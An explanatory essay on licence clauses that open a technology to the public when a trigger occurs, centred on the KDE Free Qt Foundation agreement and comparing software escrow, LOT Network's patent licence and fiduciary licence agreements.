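# Licence clauses that release a technology to the public if its owner misbehaves

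## What a release clause is and what it is meant to prevent

A release clause is a term in a contract or licence that opens a technology to the public, or passes it to named others, if a stated event occurs. People who depend on a technology that someone else controls ask for such a clause to protect themselves against that event, which might be the owner dropping the free version of its product, being bought by a competitor, going bankrupt, or starting to use its control against the people who built on its work.

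The best-documented case is Qt, a toolkit of ready-made software parts such as windows and menus, which belonged to a Norwegian company, Trolltech. In the late 1990s the volunteers of the KDE project were using it to build a free desktop for Linux computers. If Trolltech closed the toolkit or priced it out of reach, they would have to rebuild their desktop on something else. Qt Group, the present owner, writes in *Why do you have an agreement with KDE about your licensing* that the worry was that Trolltech might go bankrupt or be acquired. So in 1998 Trolltech and KDE's non-profit association set up a foundation with the right to publish Qt under a very liberal licence if the free edition lapsed. According to KDE, the arrangement survives a buy-out, a merger or a bankruptcy. Qt has since passed to Nokia, then to Digia, then to the company now named Qt Group.

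Trolltech was the *owner*, the party that holds the rights to the technology and has bound itself by the clause. The lapse of the free edition was the *trigger*, the event that activates the clause. The foundation was the *custodian*, the body entitled to declare that the trigger has occurred and to carry out the *release*, which opens the technology to the public. The volunteers feared *capture*, in which one party gains control of a technology that others depend on and uses that control against them or the public.

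An owner can capture users only if they depend on its technology, and that dependence often builds up while the terms are still generous. *Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024), a survey for the Open Source Initiative, gives the example of Terraform, a widely used infrastructure tool from HashiCorp. In August 2023, HashiCorp moved Terraform from an open-source licence to one that limits competing commercial use. Critics complained that the company had encouraged people to build their skills and systems around the tool and had then changed the terms. The older code was still open, so they started a fork, an independent continuation of the project based on that code. Users of a closed technology have no such alternative unless they negotiate one in advance, for example through a release clause.

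A release clause can open the technology even when the owner has done nothing wrong, for example if it goes bankrupt. The clause then works as insurance. A clause triggered by a broken promise has a more ambitious purpose, because it is also meant to deter the owner from breaking that promise.

### What a licence can and cannot hand over

A licence is only permission to do something that the law would otherwise prohibit. A copyright licence lets other people copy, change and distribute a program. A patent stops other people from making, using or selling an invention even if they wrote all the code themselves, so they need a separate licence for that.

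The choice of licence for a release matters because many open-source licences do not mention patents, according to the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that approves them. An owner could therefore lose its copyright monopoly in a release and still have patents to assert. Some licences deal with both. For example, *copyleft-next 0.3.1* (2016), which is in SPDX's licence list, grants copyright and patent permissions separately, but the patent permission covers only what the owner's own version needs. Someone who modifies the work and infringes a further patent only because of the modification is not covered. The licence also does not grant rights to the owner's name and trademarks, so a fork has to find a new name.

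Companies can license know-how as well as patents and copyrights. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026), which exempts certain technology licences from EU competition law, lists the "technology rights" it covers: patents, utility models, design rights, semiconductor layouts, certificates for medicines and plant varieties, software copyrights, and know-how. It defines know-how as practical information, gained from experience and testing, that is secret, substantial and identified. "Identified" means described fully enough for others to check that the information is secret and useful. An engineer's undocumented skill would fail that test and would be hard to hand over under any contract.

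Know-how is also easy to lose because it depends on secrecy. An owner who publishes it loses the trade secret, whereas a patent holder can publish the invention and keep the patent.

Permission to modify a program is nearly useless to a person who has only the finished, machine-readable version, and the Open Source Initiative holds that such a version cannot count as open source on its own. Somebody must also deliver the source code, the design files or the test data. Staff and equipment are even harder to provide, since a licence to a chip design does not give a custodian a factory. Qt was an easy case in this respect because, as far as Schoen and colleagues could tell, its source code was always available and only some of the freedoms to use it were missing, so permission was most of what the foundation needed.

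### Permissive licences, copyleft licences and open weights

A *permissive licence*, such as BSD or MIT, is an open-source licence that lets anyone reuse the code, including in closed products. A *copyleft licence*, such as the GPL, also lets anyone reuse the code, but people who distribute a modified version must license it under the same terms. The Open Source Initiative's *Permissive and Copyleft Are Not Antonyms* objects to the term "permissive" because all open-source licences permit use for any purpose, and it prefers "non-reciprocal". The objection is fair, but "permissive" is the more common term.

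How much a release harms the owner depends on whether the licence is copyleft or permissive. An owner that holds all the rights to a program can publish it under copyleft and also sell a separate licence to firms that do not want to share their own code. Qt's owners have generally worked this way. Another copyleft release would do such an owner little harm, because the copyleft version is already out. A permissive release would let its paying customers use the program for free without sharing their code.

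An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to an input. *Open weights* are weights that a developer has published so that anyone can download and run them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports no settled consensus on how open-source principles apply to open weights, since weights are not source code. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that US copyright probably does not protect weights, because they are functional and an automated process creates them. If that is right, a copyright licence to a model's weights grants very little, and the owner's control rests largely on keeping the file secret, so a release clause would have to ensure that the public gets the file.

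Opening weights is also irreversible, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the dilemma in terms close to those of capture: opening the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might concentrate a great deal of power.

### Three arrangements that look similar

The simplest way to prevent capture is to open the technology at the start, with no conditions on the owner's behaviour. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) does roughly this for a family of AI models, releasing the weights and the training and evaluation code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and using only training data that the public can obtain. Users of that version are protected if the developers later change their minds. But the developers have already given up their exclusivity, so the threat of losing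 it cannot influence what they do next. Under a release clause, the owner keeps its exclusivity for as long as it keeps its promises, which gives it a reason to keep them and makes the clause easier for a commercial company to accept than opening the technology at the start.

Other owners open a technology on a fixed date, regardless of their conduct. The Business Source License, for example, names a day on which an open-source licence takes over. *Copyleft-next* contains both a release clause and a timer of this kind. The release clause, section 7, drops the copyleft conditions as soon as the owner offers the work for a fee under terms that are not open source. It targets the business model of selling exemptions from copyleft, which the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces copyleft licences, regards as a corruption of the idea. The timer, section 8, drops the conditions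 fifteen years after the owner first distributes the work.

Many AI developers attach use restrictions to their models. Henderson and Lemley cite a licence that forbids using a model to give medical advice, and Meta's licence for Llama 2, which barred people from using its output to improve most other language models. A user who breaks such terms risks losing permission to use the model, whereas a release clause binds the owner, who loses exclusivity by breaking it. The custodian of a release clause also has only one known signatory to watch, while a developer who restricts the use of a downloadable model has to find offenders among everyone who downloaded it. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms.

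A drafter cannot easily combine an open-source release with limits on who may use the technology. Open-source licences may not discriminate against persons or purposes, and the Open Source Initiative says this includes "evil people". If a custodian releases a technology under such a licence, the owner's rivals, careless users and the company whose hostile takeover triggered the release can all use it.

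Schoen and colleagues sort delayed opening into three types. In *scheduled* relicensing, the only condition is the passage of time. In *event-driven* relicensing, an expected event prompts each opening, as when a company publishes a new version and opens the previous one. In *conditional* relicensing, the owner promises to publish once something happens, such as receiving funding or finding a suitable non-profit home.

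A clause that punishes misconduct fits none of these exactly. It has no date, and its trigger is not part of anyone's routine. Conditional relicensing comes closest, since the event may never happen, but in the survey's examples the owner hopes for the event and intends to publish. Under a punitive clause the owner intends to avoid the event, and both sides may prefer that no release ever happens. The survey's general definition covers software that a producer opens "in a planned fashion", which excludes Netscape's one-off decision to publish its browser code in 1998. A punitive release also fits that definition poorly, because it is planned only in the sense that the parties have written it down.

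The survey includes Qt, whose release clause is a fall-back in case open-source releases come unreasonably late or development ends, neither of which had happened in practice. The survey also lists the Poké Classic Framework, whose restrictive licence turns into a copyleft one if the original developer stops running a service based on the code. Both are release clauses, though neglect or abandonment triggers them more than abuse does. Most of the companies in the survey delayed opening their code for a different purpose, to protect their own sales.

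### Five questions for anyone drafting a release clause

A release clause has to specify what triggers it, who decides whether it has been triggered, what is released, to whom and how fast.

The trigger for a release clause can be an event that outsiders can observe, such as twelve months without a new version, or one that calls for judgement, such as abuse of a dominant position. An observable event is easier to prove but also easier to dodge, because an owner can release a token update in the eleventh month. A trigger that calls for judgement covers more misconduct but invites a dispute each time someone invokes it.

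Section 7 of *copyleft-next* has no custodian to decide whether the owner has made the forbidden offer. The permission widens automatically, and each user must work out whether the offer was really made. A user who wrongly concludes that it was risks infringing copyright. In *Springing Licenses*, Creative Commons examined licences that take effect on a later date or event, such as the creator's death or the recovery of a work's costs. It concluded that the practical obstacles were arguably worse than the legal ones. Users have to learn that the terms have changed, which can become quite complicated without a certain date. During the wait, the owner may also forget the promise or sign a conflicting deal. A standing custodian can watch for both problems, but much then depends on who sits on its board. At KDE's foundation, the two sides have equal numbers and KDE's representatives break ties.

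A release clause has to cover patents, documentation and build tools as well as code, and future versions as well as the present one. Otherwise an owner can move the valuable parts into a new product and leave the custodian with little of value. The KDE Free Qt Foundation's *Software License Agreement* (2015) guards against this by treating functions that the company moves to another library as still part of Qt.

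Under the Qt agreement, a foundation receives the rights, although people often assume that a release clause gives them to everyone. The developer Thiago Macieira pointed this out in a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Changes to Qt offering* (Terrier, 2020), and added that the foundation could choose to pass the rights to a single company. The text of the agreement supports him, since it allows the foundation to license the public at large but does not require it to.

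The speed of a release depends partly on the *cure period*, the time an owner has after notice to put a breach right before the release takes effect. Most owners will want one. Qt's owner gets at least three months, on top of the twelve months of delay that the main triggers require. More than a year may be tolerable for a mature software library, but far too long for a technology that loses most of its value in that time. Speed also depends on the form of the promise. If the owner has only promised to grant a licence later, the custodian may have to sue to get it. With a *present grant*, the owner gives the licence on signing and the custodian agrees not to use it until the trigger. The Qt agreement is a present grant, so the foundation already holds its licence and needs no further signature from the company.

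## The Qt agreement, term by term

When KDE's volunteers chose Qt, Trolltech let them use it, distribute it and read its source code for free, but not distribute modified versions. *The KDE/Qt License History* says this caused no trouble in practice, since Trolltech's engineers dealt quickly with bug reports. KDE worried more that Trolltech or a buyer might change the licence later. The volunteers could have written a free replacement, but KDE UserBase's *History of KDE* says that they thought matching Qt's quality would take too long, and that they put a working desktop first.

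Other programmers had started a replacement for Qt, called Harmony. *The KDE Free Qt Foundation (fwd)* (Wuebben, 1998) announced the foundation on 8 April, before anyone had signed the agreement. In response, a Harmony supporter suggested that the threat of a clone had pushed Trolltech into the arrangement. Gulbrandsen (1998), a Trolltech developer, replied that one of the company's founders had promised KDE people an arrangement the year before, at a Linux congress in Würzburg.

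The parties signed on 22 June 1998. Under the terms KDE had announced, the latest version of Qt would be released under the permissive BSD licence if Trolltech dropped the free edition for any reason. The foundation could also release Qt if Trolltech stopped developing it and went twelve months without releasing a new version.

*The KDE/Qt License History* points to two gaps in that deal. KDE still could not distribute modified versions of Qt, and Trolltech could redesign the toolkit so that KDE could not use it, while still publishing a free version on time. Trolltech closed the first gap by adopting an open-source licence and then, in 2000, the GPL, neither of which the agreement required.

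### Four owners, five agreements

Trolltech and the foundation rewrote the agreement in 2004. The new text defined the product releases more precisely and allowed termination in limited circumstances (KDE, 2004).

Nokia bought Trolltech in 2008 and signed its own agreement in July 2009. By then it had put Qt under the LGPL, a milder copyleft licence that lets closed programs use a library on certain conditions. In 2011 Nokia opened Qt's development to outside companies and individuals, and the foundation hired two lawyers to check that the terms were fair to contributors. An owner cannot pass on rights it never received, so the current agreement requires the company to get from every contributor a licence broad enough to cover a release.

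In 2012 Nokia changed its strategy and a sale of Qt looked possible. The KDE community insisted, in a statement posted by Jospoortvliet (2012), that Nokia's obligations would pass to any buyer. Digia bought Qt that September and signed a letter of commitment, then a full agreement in April 2013. It later moved Qt into a new firm, The Qt Company (now Qt Group), which signed the fifth agreement on 28 December 2015. KDE still lists that agreement as the most recent.

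Schmidt-Wischhöfer (2016), who represents KDE on the foundation's board, explains the 2015 bargain from KDE's viewpoint in *Qt is Guaranteed to Stay Free and Open*. The bargain extended the agreement, which had covered desktop Linux and Android, to Windows, macOS, iOS and Windows Phone. The company also agreed to publish its commercial-only features as free software. In return, it could put new add-ons under the GPL alone, so that makers of closed programs would have to pay for them.

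Section 9 binds later owners. The company may not transfer the Qt copyrights in a way that leaves it unable to perform the agreement, unless the recipient first agrees to the same terms. Under Section 14, the earlier owners, Nokia and Digia, remain bound by their own agreements to the extent that the present company cannot fulfil the conditions in them.

### From grant to release

In section 2 of the agreement between the KDE Free Qt Foundation and The Qt Company, the company "hereby grants" the foundation a perpetual, irrevocable, royalty-free, worldwide licence to publish Qt under the BSD licence and, if the board wishes, under other open-source licences too. The word "hereby" makes this a present grant rather than a promise to grant a licence later. The licence also covers new material as soon as the company publishes a new free edition, accepts an outside contribution or publishes unfinished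 work.

Section 3 then bars the foundation from using the licence until one of four things happens:

- Twelve months pass after an important release of the free edition without another.
- Twelve months pass after the company releases a version of Qt with no matching free edition.
- Twelve months pass after the company publishes unfinished Qt code without offering the source under the agreed free licences.
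- The board decides unanimously to use the licence.

An "Important Release" must contain bug fixes, performance improvements and new functionality, in line with industry practice for an actively developed toolkit. This is meant to stop the owner from satisfying the agreement with a token update, though the two sides could still argue about what industry practice is.

Neither a sale nor a bankruptcy triggers the clause by itself. If the company failed, the foundation would have to wait for the free releases to stop, unless the company's appointees voted to invoke the clause sooner.

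Once a trigger has occurred, the foundation must send a notice that names it and sets an exercise date at least three months away. The foundation can go ahead only if the problem still exists on that date. Here is the fastest possible sequence for a version that the company reserves for paying customers:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The company releases the version without a free edition |
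| 1 March 2028 | Twelve months have passed, and the foundation delivers its notice |
| 1 June 2028 | Earliest exercise date: if the free edition is still missing, the foundation may use its licence |

So a missed release leads to a public one after fifteen months at the earliest. KDE describes the limit as twelve months, which is when the free edition falls due, but the foundation cannot use its licence for another three. If the company published the missing edition in late May 2028, the foundation would lose its right to act on that notice. Section 3 has no harsher rule for a second offence, so an owner that did not mind the ill will could hold back each version for almost fifteen months.

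The fifteen-month figure also holds only if the foundation acts promptly. A board member has to give four weeks' notice of a meeting, unless all the members agree to less. Under the statutes of the KDE Free Qt Foundation (2013), at least three of the four members must attend, so the company's two appointees could block a first meeting by staying away. The members who did attend could then give another four weeks' notice of a second meeting, which needs no quorum. The board could lose about eight weeks this way if it waited for the twelve months to run out before calling its first meeting, but it could avoid the delay by starting early.

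### The company's exits and the courts

Section 10 lets the company terminate the agreement in only four situations: KDE stops putting a substantial part of its software under an open-source licence, KDE goes twenty-four months without an open-source release, the KDE project has obviously ceased to exist, or KDE has stopped using Qt. The company must give at least three months' notice, during which KDE can fix the problem.

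These exits make everyone's protection depend on KDE. If KDE alone moved to another toolkit, the company could terminate even if thousands of other developers still relied on free Qt. The fourth exit could also cause a dispute if KDE forked Qt after a quarrel and built its desktop on the fork, because the company might argue that KDE had stopped using Qt. The agreement defines Qt as the toolkit that the company sells "and/or" that the company and others develop, so both sides would have an argument.

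In section 13 the company accepts that money would not make up for a breach and that the foundation may seek specific performance, a court order to carry out the agreement. The drafting is slightly off, because the section refers to the company's "obligations under Section 3", but section 3 mostly restrains the foundation. Norwegian law governs the agreement, and disputes go to the Oslo City Court. The foundation might never need a court to release Qt, though, because it already has its licence and could publish without an order. The company would then have to sue if it thought the trigger had not occurred.

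### What the foundation could publish

The grant covers free editions, outside contributions, and work that the company has published but not yet released. It excludes code that the company keeps private.

This limits the remedy in the case that KDE feared most. Suppose the owner stops releasing a free edition of Qt, develops the next version privately and releases it only to paying customers. After fifteen months the foundation may publish the last free edition, along with whatever was in the public repositories. It probably has no right to publish the new version, even though withholding that version was the breach. The foundation could argue that selling software to customers counts as publishing it, because the agreement mentions public repositories only as an example. Even if it won that argument, it would still need a copy of the source code.

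The public would therefore get a toolkit more than a year old, without permission to use anything the owner had since written in private. A mature library would still be worth a lot at that age, because developers could fork it and companies could build closed products on it.

Some parts of Qt could not be released under BSD because the company does not own them. The Qt Company's *Qt Open Source Licensing* notes that one of these, the web engine, uses LGPL code from Google's Chromium browser. The BSD text attached to the agreement also contains no express patent licence.

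Section 5 contains a smaller release clause. The company may stop supporting Windows, macOS or another additional platform, but it must then publish the code specific to that platform under a BSD licence and stop serving paying customers there too. No vote or waiting period applies. If the company meets these conditions, the foundation agrees not to use its wider rights over that platform.

### Why a BSD release would hurt

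Qt is already free to anyone who accepts copyleft terms, so the threat is the change of licence. According to The Qt Company's *Obligations of the GPL and LGPL*, a manufacturer that uses Qt under the LGPL must supply the library's source code, tell users about their rights, and let them install and run a modified version of the library on the product. The company says this last requirement in practice forbids closed devices. Some add-ons are available only under the GPL, which would require the manufacturer to open its own application's source code as well.

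Customers who cannot accept this buy a commercial licence. Qt Group's *Qt Community Edition vs Commercial Qt in Defense* advertises that this licence removes all GPL and LGPL obligations for Qt. A BSD licence would also remove them, free of charge. It requires users to keep the copyright notice and disclaimer, and not to use the authors' names in endorsements.

Qt Group's *Annual Report 2025* gives net sales of €216.3 million, of which €56.8 million came from distribution licences, which customers pay for according to how many devices they produce. That revenue looks the most exposed to a release, since a manufacturer with a BSD version would have no obvious reason to pay per device. A release would be expensive for the group, but it would probably survive. It also sells testing tools and, since buying the Swedish firm IAR in 2025, other development software that the agreement does not cover,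 and many customers would go on paying for maintenance and new versions of Qt.

The directors list customers, recruitment, new technology, intellectual property and data security among the company's risks, but not the KDE agreement. The omission makes sense if they think the company can always avoid a release by publishing on time.

### Who votes and who pays

KDE's two appointees prevail in a tie with the company's two, so once one of the twelve-month triggers has occurred, the foundation can send a notice and carry out a release over the company's objection. The unanimous route in effect requires the company's consent, because its appointees can block it.

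KDE's casting vote is not enough to change the required licences or amend the statutes. Either change requires three-fourths of the board, so at least one company appointee has to agree. Trolltech's two founders may attend and speak but have no vote.

The agreement defines a simple majority by pointing to section 6 of the statutes, but this reference is wrong. In the English text of 2013, the voting rule is in article V, and article VI deals with money. A judge would probably see what the parties meant, but the error is in the rule that decides whether a release is valid.

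Article VI also makes the owner pay the foundation's costs when the foundation's capital, originally 200,000 Norwegian kroner, does not cover them. KDE e.V.'s *Report of the Board* (2025) lists Qt Group among the corporate patrons of KDE's non-profit association. In a serious dispute, the foundation would therefore be relying on its opponent for funds, though none of this suggests that KDE's representatives are lenient towards the company.

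### The dispute of 2020

In January 2020 The Qt Company announced that long-term-support releases, the versions that receive fixes for years, would go only to paying customers. The developer Ville Voutilainen wrote on Qt's development mailing list that he understood the agreement to mean the source code would still become available twelve months after the commercial release. In *Changes in Qt offering and the KDE Free Qt Foundation* (2020), KDE e.V. conceded that the new policies might be legitimate for a business but warned that they put benefits for free users at risk.

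A bigger threat became public two days after that statement, when Schmidt-Wischhöfer (2020), in *Qt, Open Source and corona*, told KDE's mailing list that the company was considering reserving all Qt releases for paying customers for their first twelve months. By this account, the company said the pandemic was forcing it to raise short-term revenue, and it knew the plan would in practice end outside contributions. It was willing to reconsider only if KDE made concessions elsewhere.

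The two sides had been renegotiating the agreement for two years. KDE wanted the company to publish free versions immediately, so that security fixes would arrive on time. The company wanted changes that would make Qt more profitable, such as permission to sell it in bundles with other software.

Schmidt-Wischhöfer acknowledged that the twelve-month delay the owner proposed was the longest the agreement allowed. When a release clause has a grace period, the owner can also see how long it can delay without triggering the release.

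The changeover might still have met the first trigger unintentionally. Suppose the company had published a free version in January, released the next version to paying customers only in July, and planned to make that version free the following July. Each version would be free within twelve months, but the two free releases would be eighteen months apart. On a literal reading, the trigger would be met after twelve months, and the foundation could act after fifteen. To be safe, the company would have needed another substantial free release in between.

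KDAB, a software firm whose business depended on Qt, also put pressure on the company. Its chief commercial officer, Adam (2020), replied within two hours that if the company delayed free releases by the maximum, KDAB would support a community-run version of Qt, make it freely available and arrange commercial support for it worldwide. KDAB did not need the release clause for any of this, because the existing copyleft licences already allowed a fork.

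The company answered on 9 April in *Qt and Open Source*, where Holländer (2020) wrote that the online discussions "do not reflect the views or plans of The Qt Company" and that the company was proud of its commitment to open source. He did not say whether anyone from the company had raised the idea with KDE. One contributor to the *Qt, Open Source and corona* thread thought the company might have been bluffing to win other changes to the agreement. That would fit both accounts, but nobody outside the talks could check it.

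The Qt Company never imposed the blanket delay. In 2023 its post for the foundation's 25th anniversary, *The KDE Free Qt Foundation*, still described Qt as available both as free software and under a paid licence. The narrower restriction remained. DevClass reported that spring that paying customers would get three years of support for the next long-term version, and KDE volunteers now maintain their own collection of fixes for it.

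KDE did not get its stronger agreement either. In September, Schmidt-Wischhöfer complained in the *Annual Report about the KDE Free Qt Foundation* (2020) of several u-turns by the company and of pressure to accept far-reaching changes at short notice "or else". KDE's representatives had refused and were waiting to hear how the company wanted to continue. By then, the company had accepted some of the foundation's proposed changes to its paid licence terms.

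Idelberger's *QT, KDE and Corona (maybe)*, a commentary for a German institute on open-source law, concluded that the agreement gave KDE a very strong bargaining position. That seems right about the worst case, in which the company closed Qt for good or went bankrupt, but less right about the delay under discussion, where KDE was asking for a protection it did not have.

### The custodian in 2025

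The mood had improved by 2025. KDE e.V.'s *Report of KDE Free Qt Working Group + Foundation* (2025), written by the volunteers who advise KDE's two board members, describes good relations with the company's appointees and closer technical cooperation. It lists "No news is good news" among its lessons.

They also reported that they had recovered access to the bank account, with difficulty and with help from Qt Group employees in Oslo. Such small administrative matters are important because a custodian may have to send formal notices, hire lawyers and publish a large body of code after years of doing none of these things. When people leave, passwords and signing rights can be lost without anyone noticing until they are needed. KDE has some protection against this. KDE e.V.'s *KDE Free Qt Working Group* lists six advisers besides the two board members, so more than two people know the agreement.

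The text of the agreement is also becoming outdated. It names the X Window System, the older software for displaying windows on Linux, as a core platform, but KDE is leaving that system for its successor, Wayland. In Pol's *Welcome to KDE’s Annual Report 2025*, KDE's desktop team announced that version 6.8 of its Plasma desktop would run only on Wayland and that support for the X session would end in early 2027.

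Under the agreement, switching from the X Window System to a successor such as Wayland requires a written resolution signed by three-fourths of the foundation's board, so at least one company appointee must sign. KDE's public summary presents the switch as something the foundation can do without further negotiation with Qt Group. The simple-majority rule in section 6 covers only the additional platforms, such as Windows. Wayland code that has already appeared in a free edition counts as Qt even without the resolution. Whether new features written only for Wayland also count is less certain until the board passes it. The working group reported that the community still had to decide when to begin.

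The working group was also talking to Qt Group about defining more clearly "what is Qt and what is not". In 2012 Digia bundled a charts package with its commercial edition, and readers of KDE's statement that year complained that the paid and free versions were drifting apart. The 2015 agreement lists Qt Charts among the covered add-ons. But it excludes any other product that the company sells, and it applies more easily to functions moved out of Qt than to functions that were never in it. An owner who wanted to weaken the clause could put its best new work in separate products without missing a release date.

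### What an unused clause proves

The foundation has never used its licence. Schmidt-Wischhöfer took the first seventeen years as proof of how well the arrangement protects Qt. The licence would go unused if the clause deterred owners from closing Qt, but also if no owner had ever wanted to close it.

Openness arguably suited the owners anyway. *The KDE/Qt License History* argued early on that KDE was excellent publicity for Trolltech and that the company's paying customers would not have accepted drastic changes to the toolkit. Trolltech's move to the GPL and Nokia's to the LGPL both went further than the agreement required. Qt Group's annual report credits outside developers with adding features and helping with quality assurance, and an owner who closed Qt would lose much of that work. Even without the foundation, closing Qt would have risked a fork like the one KDAB offered to support.

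The clause may be part of the reason openness benefited Qt's owners. In its post for the 25th anniversary, The Qt Company argues that the guarantee creates trust among developers, contributors and customers. If so, the clause helped build the community that later owners did not want to lose. An anniversary post is weak evidence for this, although the company had no obvious need to praise a restriction on itself.

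The events of 2020 are more informative because the owner's short-term interest seems, for once, to have favoured restricting Qt. The company kept long-term releases for paying customers, which the agreement permits for a year, and by KDE's account it considered doing the same with all releases. It did not propose to close Qt for longer than a year. An owner who took the clause seriously would act this way, but so might one who feared a fork. KDAB's offer came the day before the company's denial.

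There is better evidence that the agreement gave KDE a say. Digia and The Qt Company both signed letters of commitment before negotiating new terms, and the 2015 talks brought commercial features into the free edition. Schumacher (2020) observes in *The KDE Free Qt Foundation* that the agreement brought KDE into the discussions whenever the owners decided on licence changes. Without the agreement, a volunteer project would have had little standing to negotiate with Nokia over the licensing of Nokia's own software.

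## Other clauses that open a technology when a set event occurs

The Qt foundation has never used its licence, so Qt offers little evidence of what happens after such a clause is triggered. Business customers, patent holders, programmers, health charities and the US government rely on similar clauses, some of which have led to a formal demand or a handover.

### Software escrow

A hospital that buys its records system usually gets only the machine-readable program, so nobody else can fix it if the supplier closes down. Under a software escrow, the supplier deposits the source code with a third party, the escrow agent, who hands it to the customer if a stated event occurs, usually the supplier's insolvency or its failure to provide promised support.

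The escrow agent holds the code but rarely judges whether a trigger has occurred. When a customer claims that one has, the agent typically passes the claim to the supplier and waits for a short period set in the contract. It then releases the code unless the supplier objects, in which case it keeps the code until the two sides settle or an arbitrator or court decides. Escrow therefore works best when the supplier has closed and is unlikely to object, although bankruptcy law can interfere with the release. A supplier that is still trading but giving poor support has good reason to object, and the customer may wait months for code it needs urgently.

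When source code is released from escrow, the customer normally may maintain the program for its own use but may not publish or sell it. Other customers get nothing unless they have their own escrow agreements. A release therefore does the supplier little harm, so escrow is better at protecting the customer than at deterring the supplier from misbehaving.

Escrow deals with a problem that the Qt agreement leaves unresolved, because the agent holds a copy of the private source code from the start.

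The deposited copy may be unusable. Suppliers forget to send new versions, or leave out a third-party library, the build instructions or an encryption key, and nobody notices until the customer's programmers try to build the program. Agents sell verification to catch these problems. In the cheapest check, the agent confirms that the files are readable and match a list. In a fuller one, the agent builds the program from the deposit on a clean machine and compares the result with the version the customer runs. The customer usually pays, and has to pay again after a major update, so the fuller check makes sense mainly for systems the customer cannot do without. For an online service, even perfect source code is not enough, because the customer also needs its own data and somewhere to run the program.

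Most escrow agreements are confidential. Agents do release deposits, but no reliable public count shows how often this happens or how many customers could use what they received.

### Patents that become licensed when a troll gets them

A patent assertion entity, or "patent troll", makes its money by demanding payment from companies it accuses of using its patents. It often buys those patents from companies that no longer want them. Members of LOT Network, a non-profit association whose name stands for "licence on transfer", agree in advance that if one of their patents is sold to such an entity, the other members receive a licence to it.

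Under LOT Network's *LOT Agreement* (2018), each member "hereby grants to every Licensee a present, fully vested and irrevocable" licence to its patents. The licensees are the other members, who can use the licence for a patent only once that patent has passed to an assertion entity. Like Qt's, the licence is granted at the outset but takes effect later.

*Industry- and Context-Specific Licensing Topics* (Contreras, 2022) reprints a case that shows why drafters care about the word "hereby". A Stanford University researcher signed a form saying he would "agree to assign" his inventions to Stanford. He later signed a visitor's form at a company, Cetus, under which he "hereby" assigned to it what he invented there. Stanford failed to get his rights in a method for measuring HIV in blood, because it had only a promise, while Cetus's assignment took effect at once. The US Supreme Court ruled against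 Stanford in 2011.

LOT's trigger is mostly a revenue test. An assertion entity is one that, together with its affiliates, got more than half of its gross revenue over the previous twelve months from asserting patents. Each infringement complaint counts as $100,000 of assertion revenue, so that the test also covers shell companies that have sued but not yet won anything. For example, a firm that earns $300,000 a year from consulting and files four complaints has $400,000 of imputed assertion revenue out of a total of $700,000, or 57%, so it qualifies even if it has collected nothing from the suits. A firm also qualifies if its senior management has approved a plan to earn more than half its revenue from asserting patents.

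A company can pursue patent payments aggressively without meeting the test. A manufacturer with $10 billion in product sales could collect $1 billion a year from patent demands, which is far less than half its revenue. This seems deliberate, since members keep the right to sue each other over patents they still own, and a wider trigger would have put off the large patent holders that LOT needed to attract.

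Nobody has to declare that the trigger has occurred. LOT Network's administrator publishes the names of members and the dates on which they leave, but it does not rule on who is an assertion entity. A member facing a lawsuit would raise the licence as a defence, and might need to see the plaintiff's accounts to prove that it is an assertion entity. There is no cure period, so once a patent has passed to an assertion entity, members keep the licence even if the entity sells the patent to an ordinary company the next day. They are also released from claims over their use of the patent before the transfer.

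Much of the agreement deals with owners who try to avoid its terms. A member can leave on six months' notice, but every patent it holds when it leaves stays licensed, for the life of the patent, to the companies that are members at that time. If a non-member buys a member and does not join within six months, the agreement treats the member as having withdrawn, with the same result. If a company sold a patent to a troll in the two years before joining and kept a share of the proceeds, it has to give its share back if the troll collects from a member on that patent.

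Only LOT Network members benefit, which gives other companies a reason to join. In the 2018 fee schedule, membership was free for companies with annual revenue below $25 million and cost $20,000 a year for those above $1 billion. LOT Network says on its web page that it has more than 4,200 members, including half of the Fortune 100. The same page advertises a meeting in September 2024, so the figure may be about two years old.

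The law does not supply this kind of trigger, so a university that objects to its licensee becoming a patent assertion entity has to say so in the contract. Law360's *Universities May Want To Put NPE Clauses In IP Licenses* reports a 2026 ruling on a licence between Texas A&M University and a failed start-up. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, held that the licence remained active after the start-up became a patent assertion entity.

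It is hard to count how often LOT's clause has taken effect, because the licence can take effect without an announcement. A patent troll that checks the membership list before suing will not sue members, so there will be no court record.

### A clause aimed at the custodian

When many volunteers write a program together, each usually owns the copyright in their own part, so changing the licence may require the consent of hundreds of people, some of whom can no longer be reached. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a German-registered charity, drafted an agreement under which contributors hand their rights to one trustee. This creates a new risk that the trustee could make the program proprietary.

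The 2006 version of FSFE's *Fiduciary Licence Agreement* makes FSFE the trustee of contributors' rights. Those rights "shall automatically return" to the contributor if FSFE breaks free-software principles.

The word "automatically" could cause trouble because the agreement doesn't define the principles of free software, beyond mentioning the GPL and LGPL as examples of proper licences. If a contributor thought FSFE had violated those principles and FSFE disagreed, neither they nor anyone who wanted to license the program could be sure who owned the copyright. The clause also terminates "the licences granted hereunder" without making clear whether members of the public would keep theirs.

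The newer text avoids most of this. In KDE e.V.'s version of the *Fiduciary License Agreement 2.0*, the trustee promises to license contributions only under licences that the Free Software Foundation classifies as free and the Open Source Initiative has approved. Anyone can check whether a licence meets both conditions. If the trustee breaks the promise, the contributor may terminate the agreement in writing, but open-source licences already granted to the public stay in force. The agreement still has no cure period.

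This clarity requires someone to notice the breach and write a letter. Each contributor also recovers only the rights to their own work. If a trustee closed a program with 200 contributors and 30 of them terminated the agreement, the trustee would lose the rights to those 30 people's code and keep the rest. It could try to rewrite the missing code. The rights would again be scattered among contributors, which is the problem the agreement was meant to solve. Contributors could still publish their own code, because the trustee licenses it back to them from the first day.

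KDE's association adopted a version of the agreement in 2008. Signing is voluntary, and KDE e.V.'s *Fiduciary Licensing Agreement* page has a list of 68 signatories, labelled as partial. Only two of them signed version 2.0. The others remain under the text they signed, because a new version does not bind anyone who agreed to an old one. In LOT Network, by contrast, 80% of the qualified members who vote can amend the agreement for everyone, though a member that voted against the change may keep its existing patents under the old terms.

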